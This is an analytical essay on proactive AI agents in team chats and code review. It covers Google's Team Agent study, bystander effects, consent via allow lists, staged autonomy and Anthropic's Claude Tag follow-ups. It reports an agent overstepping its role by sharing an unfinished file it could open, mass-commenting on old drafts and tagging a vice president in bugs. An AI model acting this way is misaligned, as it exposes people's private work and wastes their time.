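Automated comments make recent activity a less reliable sign of progress. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz et al., 2026) analyzed 7,416 comments by reviewing bots on 4,532 pull requests written by agents. A pull request could collect many such comments before anyone with the authority to approve it had read it. Nudge tried to filter out automated comments by looking for words such as "bot" in account names, but this would miss an agent that posted from a developer's own account.

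A reviewer may also leave an agent's pull request waiting on purpose. Reviewing AI-generated code can take more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that AI-generated code took 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which asked reviewers why they put off such work, cites this finding. The analysis also found that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than those of AI agents.

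Maintainers have begun to limit the pull requests they receive. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub lets them cap each user's open pull requests, and some projects require someone to vouch for a new contributor. A tool that reminded maintainers about every overdue pull request would work against their attempts to set priorities.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents, too, often stop responding to reviewers during revisions, and recommends a strict 14-day limit. A short limit is easier to justify for an agent than for Priya because the agent won't feel discouraged, though the person who assigned it the work might.

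An agent can also investigate an old issue before anyone decides whether to close it. *CHIA* (2026) describes an automated process that examined 16 issues in CIRCT, an open-source project for hardware design tools. It skipped feature requests and issues that already had an open pull request. Agents then sorted the rest and tried to reproduce the bugs that had a clear solution. They found two that somebody had already fixed and fixed five more themselves. The test was small, but trying to reproduce a bug gives a much better reason to keep or close an issue than counting the days since the last comment.

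The researchers submitted only three of the five fixes because CIRCT's rules on AI did not allow them to submit the other two, which were for issues labeled "good first issue". Projects use this label for easy tasks that help newcomers get started, so an issue may stay untouched because experienced developers are leaving it for a newcomer.

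## Google's Team Agent in more than twenty teams

Unlike a code review system, a team chat seldom shows who has to act next or how soon. People use the same channel to brainstorm, joke, ask for help and make decisions, and an agent that joins in has to work out which they are doing. The fullest field study of such an agent, published in September 2026, covers Team Agent, which Google introduced in more than twenty of its own teams. The study draws on five months of use and more than 41,000 conversational turns. Some of the agent's developers were among the researchers.

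### What the agent could see and do

Team Agent stayed in a team's chat and could act without being asked. It could read files in the team's shared folder, comment on documents or create new ones, tag people in bug reports, react to messages with emoji and suggest meetings. It could also message people privately, sometimes about their tone, because its developers had designed it to coach teams in healthy communication. It was friendly by default and had a memory, which a team could share across several chats by adding the same instance of the agent to each.

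Teams had some ways to restrain the agent. It could send private messages only to people on an allow list that each team set up. People could also use a #NoAgent tag to mark what it should leave alone. The developers added a stricter barrier between the agent's one-on-one conversations and what it knew in the group chat, so that it could not repeat what someone had told it privately.

Because of this barrier, Team Agent could keep private information secret only by ignoring it. One participant compared the agent with a good program manager, who often acts on what people have said in private without repeating it. For example, if an engineer told the program manager that her part of a project would be late, he might steer the team away from promising a date.

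### Seventeen interviews

In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, three were program managers, two were research scientists and one was a product manager. Four had used Team Agent for five months, but eight had used it for a month or less, including four who had used it for only a week.

The researchers describe the study as a probe. *Hug Reports* (2024), which used a similar method, defines a technology probe as a working system that researchers put into everyday use to understand its users, test the technology in the field, and prompt ideas for new tools. *Environmental Interaction* (2026) describes probes in a similar way. Team Agent was a good candidate because its developers had made it highly proactive, so its strengths and faults showed quickly.

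A probe can show that a kind of problem occurs and how it arises, but not how often. The researchers deliberately chose some people who liked Team Agent and some who disliked it, and asked everyone for a time when it had helped and a time when it had done harm. A list of 17 failures would therefore reflect the questions more than the agent. The study doesn't report what share of the 41,000 turns went wrong, and the researchers suggest that later studies search such logs for the problems people described.

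The developers' involvement could have made participants more polite. To reduce this risk, the first three authors, who had no part in developing Team Agent, did the interviews and analysis. They told participants this and promised that the developers would not see raw data that identified anyone. Participants criticized the agent harshly, which suggests that the arrangement worked at least in part.

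Memory is a harder problem because the Team Agent study relies on interviews, whereas Cramton could check her students' recollections against their emails. People may have made some incidents sound clearer or funnier than they were. Google also employs many people who enjoy trying new technology, and a less enthusiastic workforce might have been less patient with the agent.

### Cues the agent misread

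One participant had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant answered that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the file. The participant had wanted to sound cheerful without sharing the poster yet, and any colleague would have understood from "can't wait to show you" that it wasn't ready to be seen. The agent treated its permission to open the file as permission to share it.

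Team Agent also caused trouble by treating every file in the team's folder as equally current. One participant said it compared documents and left comments wherever they conflicted, pointing out that one passage was wrong and another needed an update. But some of the documents were successive versions of the same one, so they were bound to conflict. The next morning, people found a batch of notifications and left their work to deal with them, which "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". Team Agent did not account for a document's age and standing, which colleagues usually remember but seldom write on the first page.

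In chat, the agent also cited outdated or speculative notes as though the team had agreed on them. When people brainstormed, it turned their discussion into documents that nobody had asked for and that, according to one participant, nobody ever opened. Each new document was another file the agent might later mistake for a decision.

In another team, Team Agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president belonged to the organization but did not fix bugs. The cue here was the division of labor, from which colleagues know that a senior manager should hear about a bug only in unusual circumstances. Microsoft's Nudge avoided this mistake by using the review record, and an organization chart is a poor substitute for that record. Engineers might also reasonably take a vice president's name on a bug as a sign that somebody has escalated it, so the tags could have misled them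 too.

In a fourth incident, people in a chat were having a lively debate, and nobody was upset. Team Agent posted that two people seemed to be talking about different things and asked whether they would like to meet. The participant who described this remembered thinking, "We're doing fine discussing right here in the chat." A productive disagreement and a quarrel can look much the same in a log, since both have many messages and conflicting opinions, but the people involved could tell them apart from tone and from how they usually argued.

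Another participant explained that an unwanted offer of this kind is worse than a useless comment because somebody has to turn the meeting down. This is an example of Schegloff's conditional relevance. Declining can also look like a wish to avoid the colleague, even though neither person wanted to meet. The post about the cleaning contractor put Ruth in a similar position.

Team Agent also missed jokes. It sent somebody a private message objecting to the language and mood of a sarcastic remark, which "freaked" out the participant who reported it. A colleague who found the joke unkind might have said the same thing, but would have known the speaker, the target and the history between them.

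| What happened | What the agent had to go on | The cue it missed |
|---|---|---|
| It shared the unfinished poster | A file it could open and a chat about it | The author's "not yet" |
| It flagged old drafts as contradictions | Differences between documents | Which version was current |
| It tagged a vice president in 16 bugs | The person's place in the organization | Who normally deals with bugs |
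| It offered to mediate a debate | Many messages and differing views | That people were enjoying the discussion, or at least getting somewhere |
| It objected to a joke | Harsh words | Sarcasm |

The researchers conclude that Team Agent could process facts about a conversation, such as the number of messages or how long replies took, but not what those facts meant to the people in it. Wider access would not have solved this. The agent shared the poster because it could open the file, and one participant worried about it carrying something it had learned in a group of 20 people into one of 1,500. Another participant said that even some engineers had trouble judging which information they could share widely and which should stay within the team.

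### When a reply stopped people from helping

Colleagues normally step in when they notice that nobody has answered a request for help in a team chat. The participant with the poster said that Team Agent made this less likely by creating a bystander effect. When the agent reacted to a thread, other people assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and said nothing, "but really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all".

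The bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present, can also occur in writing. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, sent 400 students an email in which an apparent fellow student asked for the library's web address. Each email appeared to have gone to nobody else, one other person, 14 others or 49 others. Of the students who saw no other recipients or only one, 36 percent replied, compared with 14 percent of those who saw 14 or 49 others.

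One extra recipient made almost no difference to replies, and 49 others reduced them no more than 14 did. The students didn't know the sender, whereas team members have reasons to help each other and will meet again. Blair and colleagues describe an earlier study by Markey in 400 chat rooms, where questions to the whole room took longer to be answered when more people were present. The delay almost disappeared when Markey's helper asked one person by name.

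People usually explain these results by saying that responsibility spreads thinly over a group. Hudson and Bruckman (2004), in *The Bystander Effect*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- People fear looking foolish in front of others.
- They take other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.
- They hold back because someone else is acting, or seems to be.
- They feel only a small share of the responsibility.

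The third, which psychologists call blocking, fits the participant's account best. Colleagues in the team chat stayed away because they could see that the agent had answered, whereas the students in the library experiment could not see whether anyone had replied.

Suppose Hana asks her team's channel at ten o'clock why the test server is down. An agent replies within seconds with standard restart steps, which she has already tried. Her colleague Viktor, who knows the cause, opens the channel at half past ten, sees a reply under her question and goes back to work. Without the agent's reply, he would have seen that her question was still unanswered.

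The remedy depends on the cause. If too many people share responsibility, Hana can address Viktor by name. If people think someone is handling the question, the agent needs to make clear that this isn't so, perhaps by saying that no person has picked it up yet. A tool that searches for unanswered messages might not help, because the thread already has a reply. The same problem arises with pull requests that have comments from reviewing bots but are still waiting for a person.

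An experiment with an artificial partner offers some indirect support. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, had people stop a growing circle on a screen before they lost too many points. In some rounds, people believed that "Bobby", a virtual partner, might stop it instead, and they reported feeling less in control when Bobby could act. In a second experiment, Bobby's presence alone did not have this effect. An indirect measure, based on how close together people judged an action and its result to be, suggested a stronger sense of control, so Le and colleagues do not conclude that every part of that sense had weakened. The study also measured people's feelings about a game, whereas the participant complained about colleagues who failed to help.

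How a company presents an agent may matter too. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which the consulting firm BCG had people check the same workplace document for errors. Some believed it came from a human employee, others from an AI tool, and others from a named AI "employee". People in the last group found fewer errors, felt less accountable for mistakes and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the work. One team using Team Agent gave its agent a name and female pronouns. If the BCG result carries over to chat, the name and pronouns could make people more willing to leave a matter to the agent, though nobody has tested that in these teams.

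There is also evidence that agents can make a discussion livelier. For *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), Chakraborty, You and Banerjee ran nine online discussions with 221 students over four days. In discussions without AI, 63 percent of the students who posted got no reply. The share was 27 percent with a generic AI agent and 21 percent with agents that had individual personas. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, but those whose reply came later had typically left.

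The students' replies to one another are more relevant to the bystander effect. They averaged 0.48 per person without AI, 0.35 with the generic agent and 0.50 with the personas. The generic agent may have displaced some human replies, and the personas apparently did not, but with only nine discussions, one or two talkative groups could account for a difference of this size. Students could not reliably tell whether AI was taking part, and about 61 percent of those in the human-only discussions thought it was.

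Chakraborty and colleagues measured whether people got a reply, which is a sensible test for a discussion, where almost any response can keep the conversation going. But Hana needs a working server, and a reply that doesn't help her may be worse than none. The only evidence for the bystander effect in Team Agent's chats is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible and guarding against it takes little effort.

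### Emoji that no longer meant "I'm on it"

People often signal without words that they have taken on a task. Slack, which makes a widely used chat program, suggests that people volunteer for a request by reacting with an eyes emoji, to show they are going to look, and add a check mark when the work is done. Like the engineer's name on a bug report, the eyes show everyone else that someone has taken the request, and adding them takes one click.

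Team Agent also reacted to messages with emoji. One participant said that teammates used emoji to show that they had seen something or taken care of it, and that the agent's reactions could "muddle the waters". People then had to work out what a reaction meant. If the agent adds an eyes emoji because it has read a message, colleagues may think it has started on the request. A thumbs-up could mean agreement, receipt or friendliness.

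The friendly manner that some people liked was therefore part of the problem. Reactions make an agent seem sociable while demanding very little attention, but a team that uses them to divide up work has to take them seriously. A simple rule would probably help, such as letting the agent use the eyes reaction only when it has begun a task and will report the outcome. Following this rule requires little knowledge of the team, unlike recognizing sarcasm or judging the status of an old draft.

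### Conversations that moved elsewhere

Several participants felt watched. One compared the agent to "big brother". Another had begun to feel they had to be positive all the time, in case Team Agent complained about their tone. A third had tried to build a chat where people could be candid, and thought the agent's presence undermined it.

The researchers point out that Team Agent collected and stored data in functionally the same way as the company's email and chat systems, which nobody seemed to mind. Unlike those systems, it also took part in the team's communication, and could write to someone who had made a sarcastic remark.

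Some people moved their conversations away from the agent. One took discussions about hiring out of a channel for team leaders. Another switched to chats without agents to keep a sense of autonomy. A third thought their team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived, but the researchers did not measure how much anyone posted.

Moving a hiring discussion to a private chat can be a good decision. Confidential matters often belong in a smaller group, and people used private chats long before Team Agent. But private chats prevent other colleagues from learning by reading along, much as the information assistant in the Underground control room learned by overhearing calls. For example, a new employee may learn how the team handles a difficult customer by reading a thread that wasn't addressed to them. If candid discussion moves to private chats, colleagues will still see announcements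 in the shared channel but learn much less there about what the team is doing.

The agent also loses information. When people move a delicate decision out of the main channel, the agent sees only that the discussion there has stopped, and it is less able to work out why. Its follow-ups are then more likely to be mistaken, and each mistake gives people another reason to talk elsewhere. The study doesn't show this happening, but it is a risk for any agent that treats the channel it can read as the whole of the team's work.

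### Where Team Agent helped

Some participants valued Team Agent highly, and one called it a "lifesaver". People used it to keep track of changing projects, handle administrative tasks and connect related work in different teams. Several of the successes involved the same kinds of action as the failures.

One participant had posted a design document in a chat, where it went unnoticed for a month. Then a technical lead asked Team Agent to suggest a good design document, and it suggested this one, which the lead approved. The silence in this case was due to neglect, but the agent did not detect that, because it found the document only when the lead asked. The author had already shared the document, so nobody had to guess whether it was ready for others to see.

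When two users were taking over the conversation in a channel of 1,500 people, Team Agent suggested they continue in a side thread. A participant thought it had "acted very nicely". The number of messages was a good cue in this case, because a long exchange between two people disturbs everyone else in a channel that size, whatever it is about. The suggestion also let the two keep talking. A person might have hesitated to suggest this to colleagues in front of 1,500 people.

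| Type of action | When it was unwelcome | When it was welcome | A likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing up a document | The unfinished poster | The design document lost in chat | The design document's author had already shared it, and somebody asked |
| Suggesting a meeting | A debate that was going well | A long back-and-forth | Whether people still found the chat useful |
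| Sending a private message | A complaint about a joke | A warning that work had drifted from the team's plan | The plan gave the agent something to compare the work with |
| Looking for errors | Comments on old drafts | An obscure bug that nobody had found | Engineers can test a bug, while old drafts are supposed to differ |

The participant who considered the bug remarkable thought no human would have reached it the way the agent did, but also complained that the agent had misdiagnosed other situations and cluttered documents. A team that switched off unrequested searches would have avoided the clutter but would probably have missed the bug.

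Some participants wanted Team Agent to challenge them or their colleagues. The person who wrote the design document was glad when the agent told them privately that their work had strayed from the plan. Another participant wanted it to nudge collaborators about unfinished tasks. A third argued that a good technical program manager challenges people, and did not want the agent to be too deferential. A manager said it could be useful if the agent pointed out a manager's bad behavior in chat when nobody else dared to.

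The last two were describing an agent they wanted. Wanting colleagues to get reminders is also different from enjoying one's own, as the TaskBot trial suggested. The design document's author is more persuasive, having received reminders from an agent. Even so, this participant noted that some colleagues disliked an agent telling them what to do, and the participant who wanted less deference described the same feeling as being "babysat".

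Participants disagreed most sharply about feedback on themselves. One said feedback was a manager's job and should never come from an agent, and another would welcome career advice from senior colleagues but strongly dislike it from software. Some also took praise for the flattery chatbots are known for, and the manager who could imagine the agent calling out bad behavior did not want it to praise them or be excited for them. Messages about plans or deadlines seem safer, since the recipient can check whether they are right.

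### An allow list did not feel like consent

Private messages from Team Agent were supposed to be opt-in, but one participant complained, "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it." The researchers see this as a failure of practice and point to the agent's administrator on each team, since much depends on how that person fills in the allow list and tells colleagues about it. If an administrator adds everyone and mentions it once in a meeting, the system will have a record of permission that some members may not remember giving.

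Other workplace tools have similar gaps. Reworked, a trade publication, points out that an organization can opt in to a Salesforce feature that transcribes calls, while colleagues, clients and contractors on the call may get no notice. The problem is harder in a large chat channel, where somebody has to decide for 1,500 people whether an agent may post, and most of them will learn of the decision only when it does.

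Apache's lazy consensus doesn't require asking each person either, but it gives people a chance to object beforehand. The participant who complained had apparently missed the decision and had no such chance. Letting people add their own names to the list would be slower, but each name would then show that the person had chosen to be on it.

People also need to be able to withdraw consent. One participant described telling the agent to respond less and getting a cheerful "Sure", with no way to see what had changed in its memory or whether the instruction would last. Another participant's lead used a team-wide channel to tell the agent to "stop talking". The agent replied privately that it appreciated the feedback but would have preferred to receive it in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group, but someone who just wanted the agent to stop could easily have found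 it exasperating.

The #NoAgent tag addresses part of this, but people who want to be left alone have to think of the agent before writing something it shouldn't act on. The person with the poster could hardly have expected a cheerful answer to a colleague to need a tag.

The researchers argue that people tolerate mistakes more readily when they feel they had a say in using the agent. The participant from the team whose vice president appeared in 16 bugs, for example, was "not incredibly frustrated" and regarded the problems as part of learning something new. By contrast, a participant who felt the company had thrust Team Agent upon them described it as "the person who speaks the most who is least invited".

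The argument is reasonable, but interviews conducted afterward cannot establish cause. People who like new technology may both volunteer to use it and forgive its faults, and someone who has had a bad experience may remember the introduction as more forced than it was. The researchers recommend that each team decide for itself whether to adopt such an agent. That would be worthwhile even if it didn't make people more patient with the agent, because a team can judge better than a head office in which channels its members need to speak candidly.

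### Autonomy earned in steps

Several participants compared Team Agent to a new employee who had skipped the trial period. People normally give a junior colleague easy tasks, then harder ones if the work is good. Team Agent had nearly all its powers from the start. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," said one participant, who added that they might accept more independence if the agent had earned it. The researchers propose that teams keep an agent's proactive abilities narrow at first and extend them as it proves competent.

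Some teams had already tried starting small. One treated the agent like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where members could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them. Another kept it in what a participant called a "walled garden". Starting small also helps the agent stay useful later. One participant had learned early on not to trust it and began ignoring it, and so would have missed a good suggestion too.

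Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show that people extend trust gradually. According to The Decoder, new users let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. Experienced users may be people for whom the tool worked well from the start, since others would have given up.

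A programmer who lets a coding agent run unattended bears most of the consequences, but in a team chat, the person who extends an agent's powers is often not the one it interrupts. An administrator who finds the agent's summaries useful may let it post reminders too, and Ruth then has to answer them.

A second difficulty is that an agent's abilities are uneven. One participant observed that Team Agent could be great at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong". People tend to extend their trust in a colleague from one task to another, because someone careful with code is often careful in meetings. An agent's success at diagnosing bugs, however, is little evidence that it knows when to stay out of a debate.

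Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, offer a more precise version of earned autonomy that deals with this. An agent earns independence separately for each skill:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch people work, without producing anything | Guides it |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no effect | Checks every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves each piece before it has any effect outside |
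| Autonomous | Act alone under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

An agent leaves the observation stage when a person authorizes it. After that, it moves up only if people are correcting it less often than before, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a person approves the promotion. Where a reliable automatic score of its work exists, enough of its output must pass that too. If quality falls, the system takes the independence away automatically. *Soei* (2026) proposes something similar for coding agents, with five levels, and notes that an agent could lose its level if an upgrade to the underlying model makes its work less reliable. This is sensible, because an upgrade can change an agent's behavior overnight without changing its name or icon.

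Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking. In a team chat, few corrections can also mean that people aren't using the agent. The participant who ignored Team Agent would have generated no corrections, and neither would people who had moved to a private chat. Promoting the agent because it received few corrections would mean treating silence as consent, much as Cramton's students did. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring whether reviewers are still paying attention and occasionally testing them with planted checks. That suits one professional who reviews an assistant's drafts better than a channel where nobody has the job of reviewing.

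The proposal is also largely untested. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company developing such a system, and their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with another AI model as the judge. Scores fell when the topic changed and recovered after the system switched methods. Neither the pilot nor the Team Agent study tested whether agents that earned their autonomy caused less trouble than agents that had it from the start, which would require a controlled comparison.

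An agent that only watches would not have shared the poster or tagged the vice president, but it might still have felt like "big brother". Weber and Taneja accept that an organization has to settle its legal right to observe people, and those people's own rights, before the observation stage begins. Caution can also delay the benefits. The researchers found that high proactivity was behind both Team Agent's best results and its worst failures, so a team that allows only requested answers for the first three months may wait that long for help with something like the obscure bug.

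An agent could take on automated follow-ups in small steps. The one in Tom's channel might begin by keeping a list of open matters that only he sees. It could later draft reminders for him to send or delete, and post in the channel last, if at all. Each draft he deleted would correct the agent by showing that a reminder was unwelcome, without making Ruth explain why. The agent would need to draw specific lessons from these deletions, since Tom may delete three reminders about contracts and still be glad of one about the broken printer.

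## Claude Tag and the meaning of a quiet thread

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in beta on June 23, 2026, works in a company's Slack channels much as Team Agent worked in Google's chats. Everyone in a channel shares the same Claude, and anyone can tag @Claude to give it a task. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), companies can also enable an "ambient" behavior, in which Claude tells people things it expects them to need and follows up on threads or tasks "that have gone quiet without being resolved".

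Claude can see that a thread has gone quiet, but it often has to infer whether anyone has resolved the matter. In the Fortune article *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Nolan (2026) described quiet threads as threads or tasks "that have been forgotten". As Cramton's students found, forgetting is only one of many reasons for silence, but a follow-up helps most when someone has forgotten.

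Other companies want their agents in the same channels. *Claude Tag Lands in Slack, and Project Teams Get an AI* (Law, 2026) lists OpenAI's Workspace Agents and Salesforce's Slackbot among Claude Tag's competitors. Ando, another rival, launched in September 2026.

### Following up on request

People can also ask Claude for a follow-up, much as they could with TaskBot. Anthropic's tutorial *Best practices for using @Claude* suggests asking it to check back in three days on whether a fix has held, or to post when a thread goes quiet. Anthropic's *Track projects and chase approvals* offers a message that people can paste into a channel to have Claude check a design review every weekday, nudge the reviewers in the thread after two weekdays without a reply, and announce the approval when it arrives. The message defines "done" as approved, so a passing comment from a reviewer doesn't count.

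This is a sensible use of an agent. As with code reviews at Microsoft and Meta, everyone knows that a review is due and who has to do it. The person who sets the two-day limit can also consider how the reviewers work.

Anthropic also suggests a daily digest of what moved, what is blocked and "what hasn't been touched in three days". It recommends a number so that finding stalled work doesn't depend on "someone's sense of what counts as stale". A fixed number helps a newcomer who hasn't developed that sense. But Tom didn't chase Ruth because he had a sense of how long she takes over contracts. A digest would at least list his proposal without asking her for an answer.

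One customer quoted on Anthropic's product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, credits Claude with handling the "follow-ups and chasing that always fell through the cracks" in organizing conferences. The quote is advertising, but the claim is plausible because planning an event involves many small tasks with deadlines.

How much Claude can learn about a quiet thread depends on where people discussed it. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* explains that Claude can't see anything they said only aloud or in direct messages. Claude can also miss the most recent messages in a long thread, because when somebody mentions it partway through, it gets up to 50 messages from the start, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. In a thread of 70 messages, the one that explains why everybody stopped is probably near the end, where Claude may not see it.

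### From single messages to the whole channel

At first, a small program called a classifier decided when Claude should speak unprompted. It looked at each new message separately and chose yes or no. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (August 13, 2026) gives an example in which two engineers are looking into the same bug. One posts a theory, and the other posts evidence for it. Neither asks for anything, so the classifier does nothing both times. Read together, the messages point to an investigation that neither engineer has time for.

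Anthropic has now removed the classifier. Claude itself uses the rest of the channel, its memory and any standing instructions to choose one of four moves:

- Reply directly, when it has a short answer that people can verify and don't already know.
- Open a thread and start longer work.
- Pass the message to work it already has under way.
- Say nothing.

In the example, Claude opens a thread, starts the investigation and brings in both engineers. This would help if they were as busy as the example assumes. But the engineers could have posted the same messages if they had already agreed to compare notes over lunch.

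Anthropic grades Claude's choices against a rubric that includes how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better suited to respond. The third criterion might have helped with the bystander effect that one participant described in Google's chats. Anthropic gives these criteria as examples of its principles and does not explain how it weighs them or who does the grading. None of the three directly covers the burden a question places on the person who has to answer it.

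Anthropic says the change made Claude "roughly 30% better" at determining when to respond unprompted. The announcement gives no baseline and describes no test, so it is hard to know what improved. The figure may refer to a reduction in mistakes or to scores on the rubric. It is unlikely to mean that the share of correct decisions rose by 30 percent, because Anthropic also says that in most channels the right response to most messages is silence. If that is true of 95 messages in 100, an agent that never speaks is already right 95 percent of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

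The effect of a 30 percent cut in mistakes on a team could depend on which mistakes were cut. Suppose that, over 1,000 messages, the old version missed 30 chances to help and posted 30 unwanted comments. Cutting these 60 mistakes to 42 could leave 12 missed chances and 30 unwanted comments, or 30 missed chances and 12 unwanted comments. Only the second outcome would interrupt people less. The figure also seems to concern how Claude responds to new messages, so it is weak evidence of how well Claude judges a thread that has been quiet for days.

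### What was on by default

Accounts conflict on how much Claude did unprompted at launch. On launch day, Anthropic's tutorial said that Claude responded only when tagged, unless users had told it to do more. The tutorial called this "the right place to start" and said an administrator could turn on proactive replies where they weren't available. A week later, Law reported that Anthropic advised teams to keep ambient mode off until they understood it. But on June 24, Anthropic's documentation already described Claude as sometimes answering messages that didn't mention it. By July 14, Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* called Claude "an ambient presence in the channel".

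| Date in 2026 | Where | What Claude did with channel messages that didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Anthropic's tutorial | Nothing, unless somebody had told it to be more active |
| June 24 | Anthropic's documentation | Replied if it judged that a reply was warranted |
| July 14 | Anthropic's documentation | The same, but it stopped in channels that gave it nothing to respond to |
| August 13 | Anthropic's announcement | Replied if useful, unless a member switched "Respond automatically" off |
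| November 22 | Anthropic's documentation | Replied if useful, with "Respond automatically" explicitly the default |
| December 4 | Anthropic's documentation | The same default, including in channels with guests if an administrator had allowed Claude there |

The tutorial and the documentation may have described different settings, or one may have been out of date. By November it was clear that if a team added Claude to an ordinary channel, it would reply unprompted unless somebody switched that off.

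This does not establish that Claude chased quiet threads by default. Claude can reply only to a message, and a quiet thread has no new ones. In July, Anthropic told people who wanted Claude to work without a message to set up a routine, a standing job such as a daily check. None of the four moves announced in August is a follow-up on an old thread, although a new message elsewhere in the channel might lead Claude back to one.

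Anthropic's product page says that Claude "surfaces the thread that went quiet" without waiting for a request. *What is Claude Tag?*, an Anthropic help page, says Claude can tag people when a thread stalls. So unprompted replies were on by default by November at the latest. Follow-ups on quiet threads were available from the start, but it is unclear how often a team got them without asking.

### Ways to quiet it

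If Claude keeps concluding that it has nothing to add to a channel, it "goes to sleep", in Anthropic's words, until somebody mentions it. Members can also quiet it with an instruction in plain language or with the "Respond automatically" switch. According to Anthropic's settings guide, the switch is on a page that members can open from any of Claude's replies in the channel, though administrators can lock the switch. Any member can remove Claude from the channel unless the company restricts that command.

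Team Agent's users could ask it to respond less but couldn't see what had changed. Claude confirms a new instruction, and people can ask what it remembers. In July, Anthropic explained that a message under the name "Claude" alone was an unprompted contribution, while a name with a description in brackets, such as "Claude [reviewing the launch checklist]", marked work on a task. The name doesn't show who asked for the task, but administrators can see that in a log.

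The controls apply to whole threads or channels, so a setting won't suit everyone equally. If Ruth switched off automatic replies, she would also switch them off for colleagues who liked them. According to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*, she could also mute a single thread, but that would not affect routines. Anyone in the channel can disable a routine, so Ruth could disable one she didn't want, but she would probably discover it only when it posted about her.

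Claude can be silent too, and Anthropic tells users that a quiet thread usually means it is "mid-task, not stuck". For longer tasks, users can open the thread and see a checklist that Claude updates as it works. They can also send a status command, which Claude answers in a note only they can see, without interrupting the work (Anthropic's troubleshooting guide). Dourish and Bellotti preferred this kind of information. An agent usually has no such checklist for a silent colleague, so it has to guess the reason or ask.

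### A request unanswered for 48 hours

For example, suppose Sofia asks in her team's channel whether Daniel can approve the deposit for a conference venue. After 48 hours, nobody has replied, and the agent has to decide whether to post a follow-up that names Daniel.

It needs a starting estimate, called a prior, of how often each explanation applies to requests like this one. It also needs to know how likely 48 hours of silence would be if each explanation were true. If Daniel has forgotten, silence is very likely. If he is already talking to the venue, there is perhaps an even chance he would have mentioned it by now.

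Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation after the silence is its prior times the chance of silence under that explanation, divided by the total of those products (0.68).

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of silence | Prior × chance | Probability after the silence | Value of a public follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel forgot | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.20 | +5 |
| He is working on it elsewhere | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.26 | −1 |
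| He is deliberately waiting | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.24 | −2 |
| He is quietly refusing | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.13 | −4 |
| They settled it elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.18 | −1 |

Daniel's silence raises the probability that he forgot only from 0.15 to about 0.20, because he would be almost as likely to stay silent if he were waiting or refusing.

The last column measures the effect of a follow-up in points, where one point is the nuisance of an unnecessary question. If Daniel forgot, the follow-up is worth five points. If he is waiting, he has to explain why, which costs two. If he hoped Sofia would drop the idea, he now has to refuse her in front of the team, which costs four. Doing nothing counts as zero. Weighting each value by its probability gives the expected value of a public follow-up:

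(0.20 × 5) − (0.26 × 1) − (0.24 × 2) − (0.13 × 4) − (0.18 × 1) ≈ −0.44

On these numbers, the agent should stay quiet. If asking Daniel privately halved all the downsides, the expected value would rise to about +0.28, and the follow-up would be worthwhile. A private message might be less useful, since nobody else would learn that Sofia was waiting. It would still be worth sending if its benefit when Daniel had forgotten was more than about 3.6 points, rather than the full five.

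Claude Tag is less suited to this than TaskBot was. According to Anthropic, a routine in a channel doesn't message people directly, except to tell whoever set it up that it has finished or failed. Sofia could instead set up a reminder in her direct messages with Claude, then decide herself whether to ask Daniel.

### Looking for signs of work

Before posting, the agent could search the team's files and trackers for something linked to the request, such as a draft contract with the venue. The chance that it finds nothing is 0.9 if Daniel forgot, 0.1 if he is working on it elsewhere, 0.8 if he is waiting, 0.9 if he is refusing, and 0.5 if they settled it elsewhere. If it does find nothing, and the two clues are independent under each explanation, the agent can update its estimates by multiplying again.

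| Explanation | After the silence | After finding no linked work |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel forgot | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| He is working on it elsewhere | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| He is deliberately waiting | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| He is quietly refusing | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| They settled it elsewhere | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The search makes it very unlikely that Daniel is working on the request, but following up if he was would have been one of the least harmful mistakes. The search also makes the more harmful mistakes more likely. A public follow-up is now worth about −0.12, which is better than before but still worse than doing nothing. A private one is worth about +0.68.

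Searching more places for linked work would not help much, because people who have forgotten, are waiting or are refusing all tend to leave only an unanswered message. The agent needs a clue that distinguishes these cases, such as a note from Daniel that he will look at deposits after Thursday's budget meeting.

### Horvitz's decision rule

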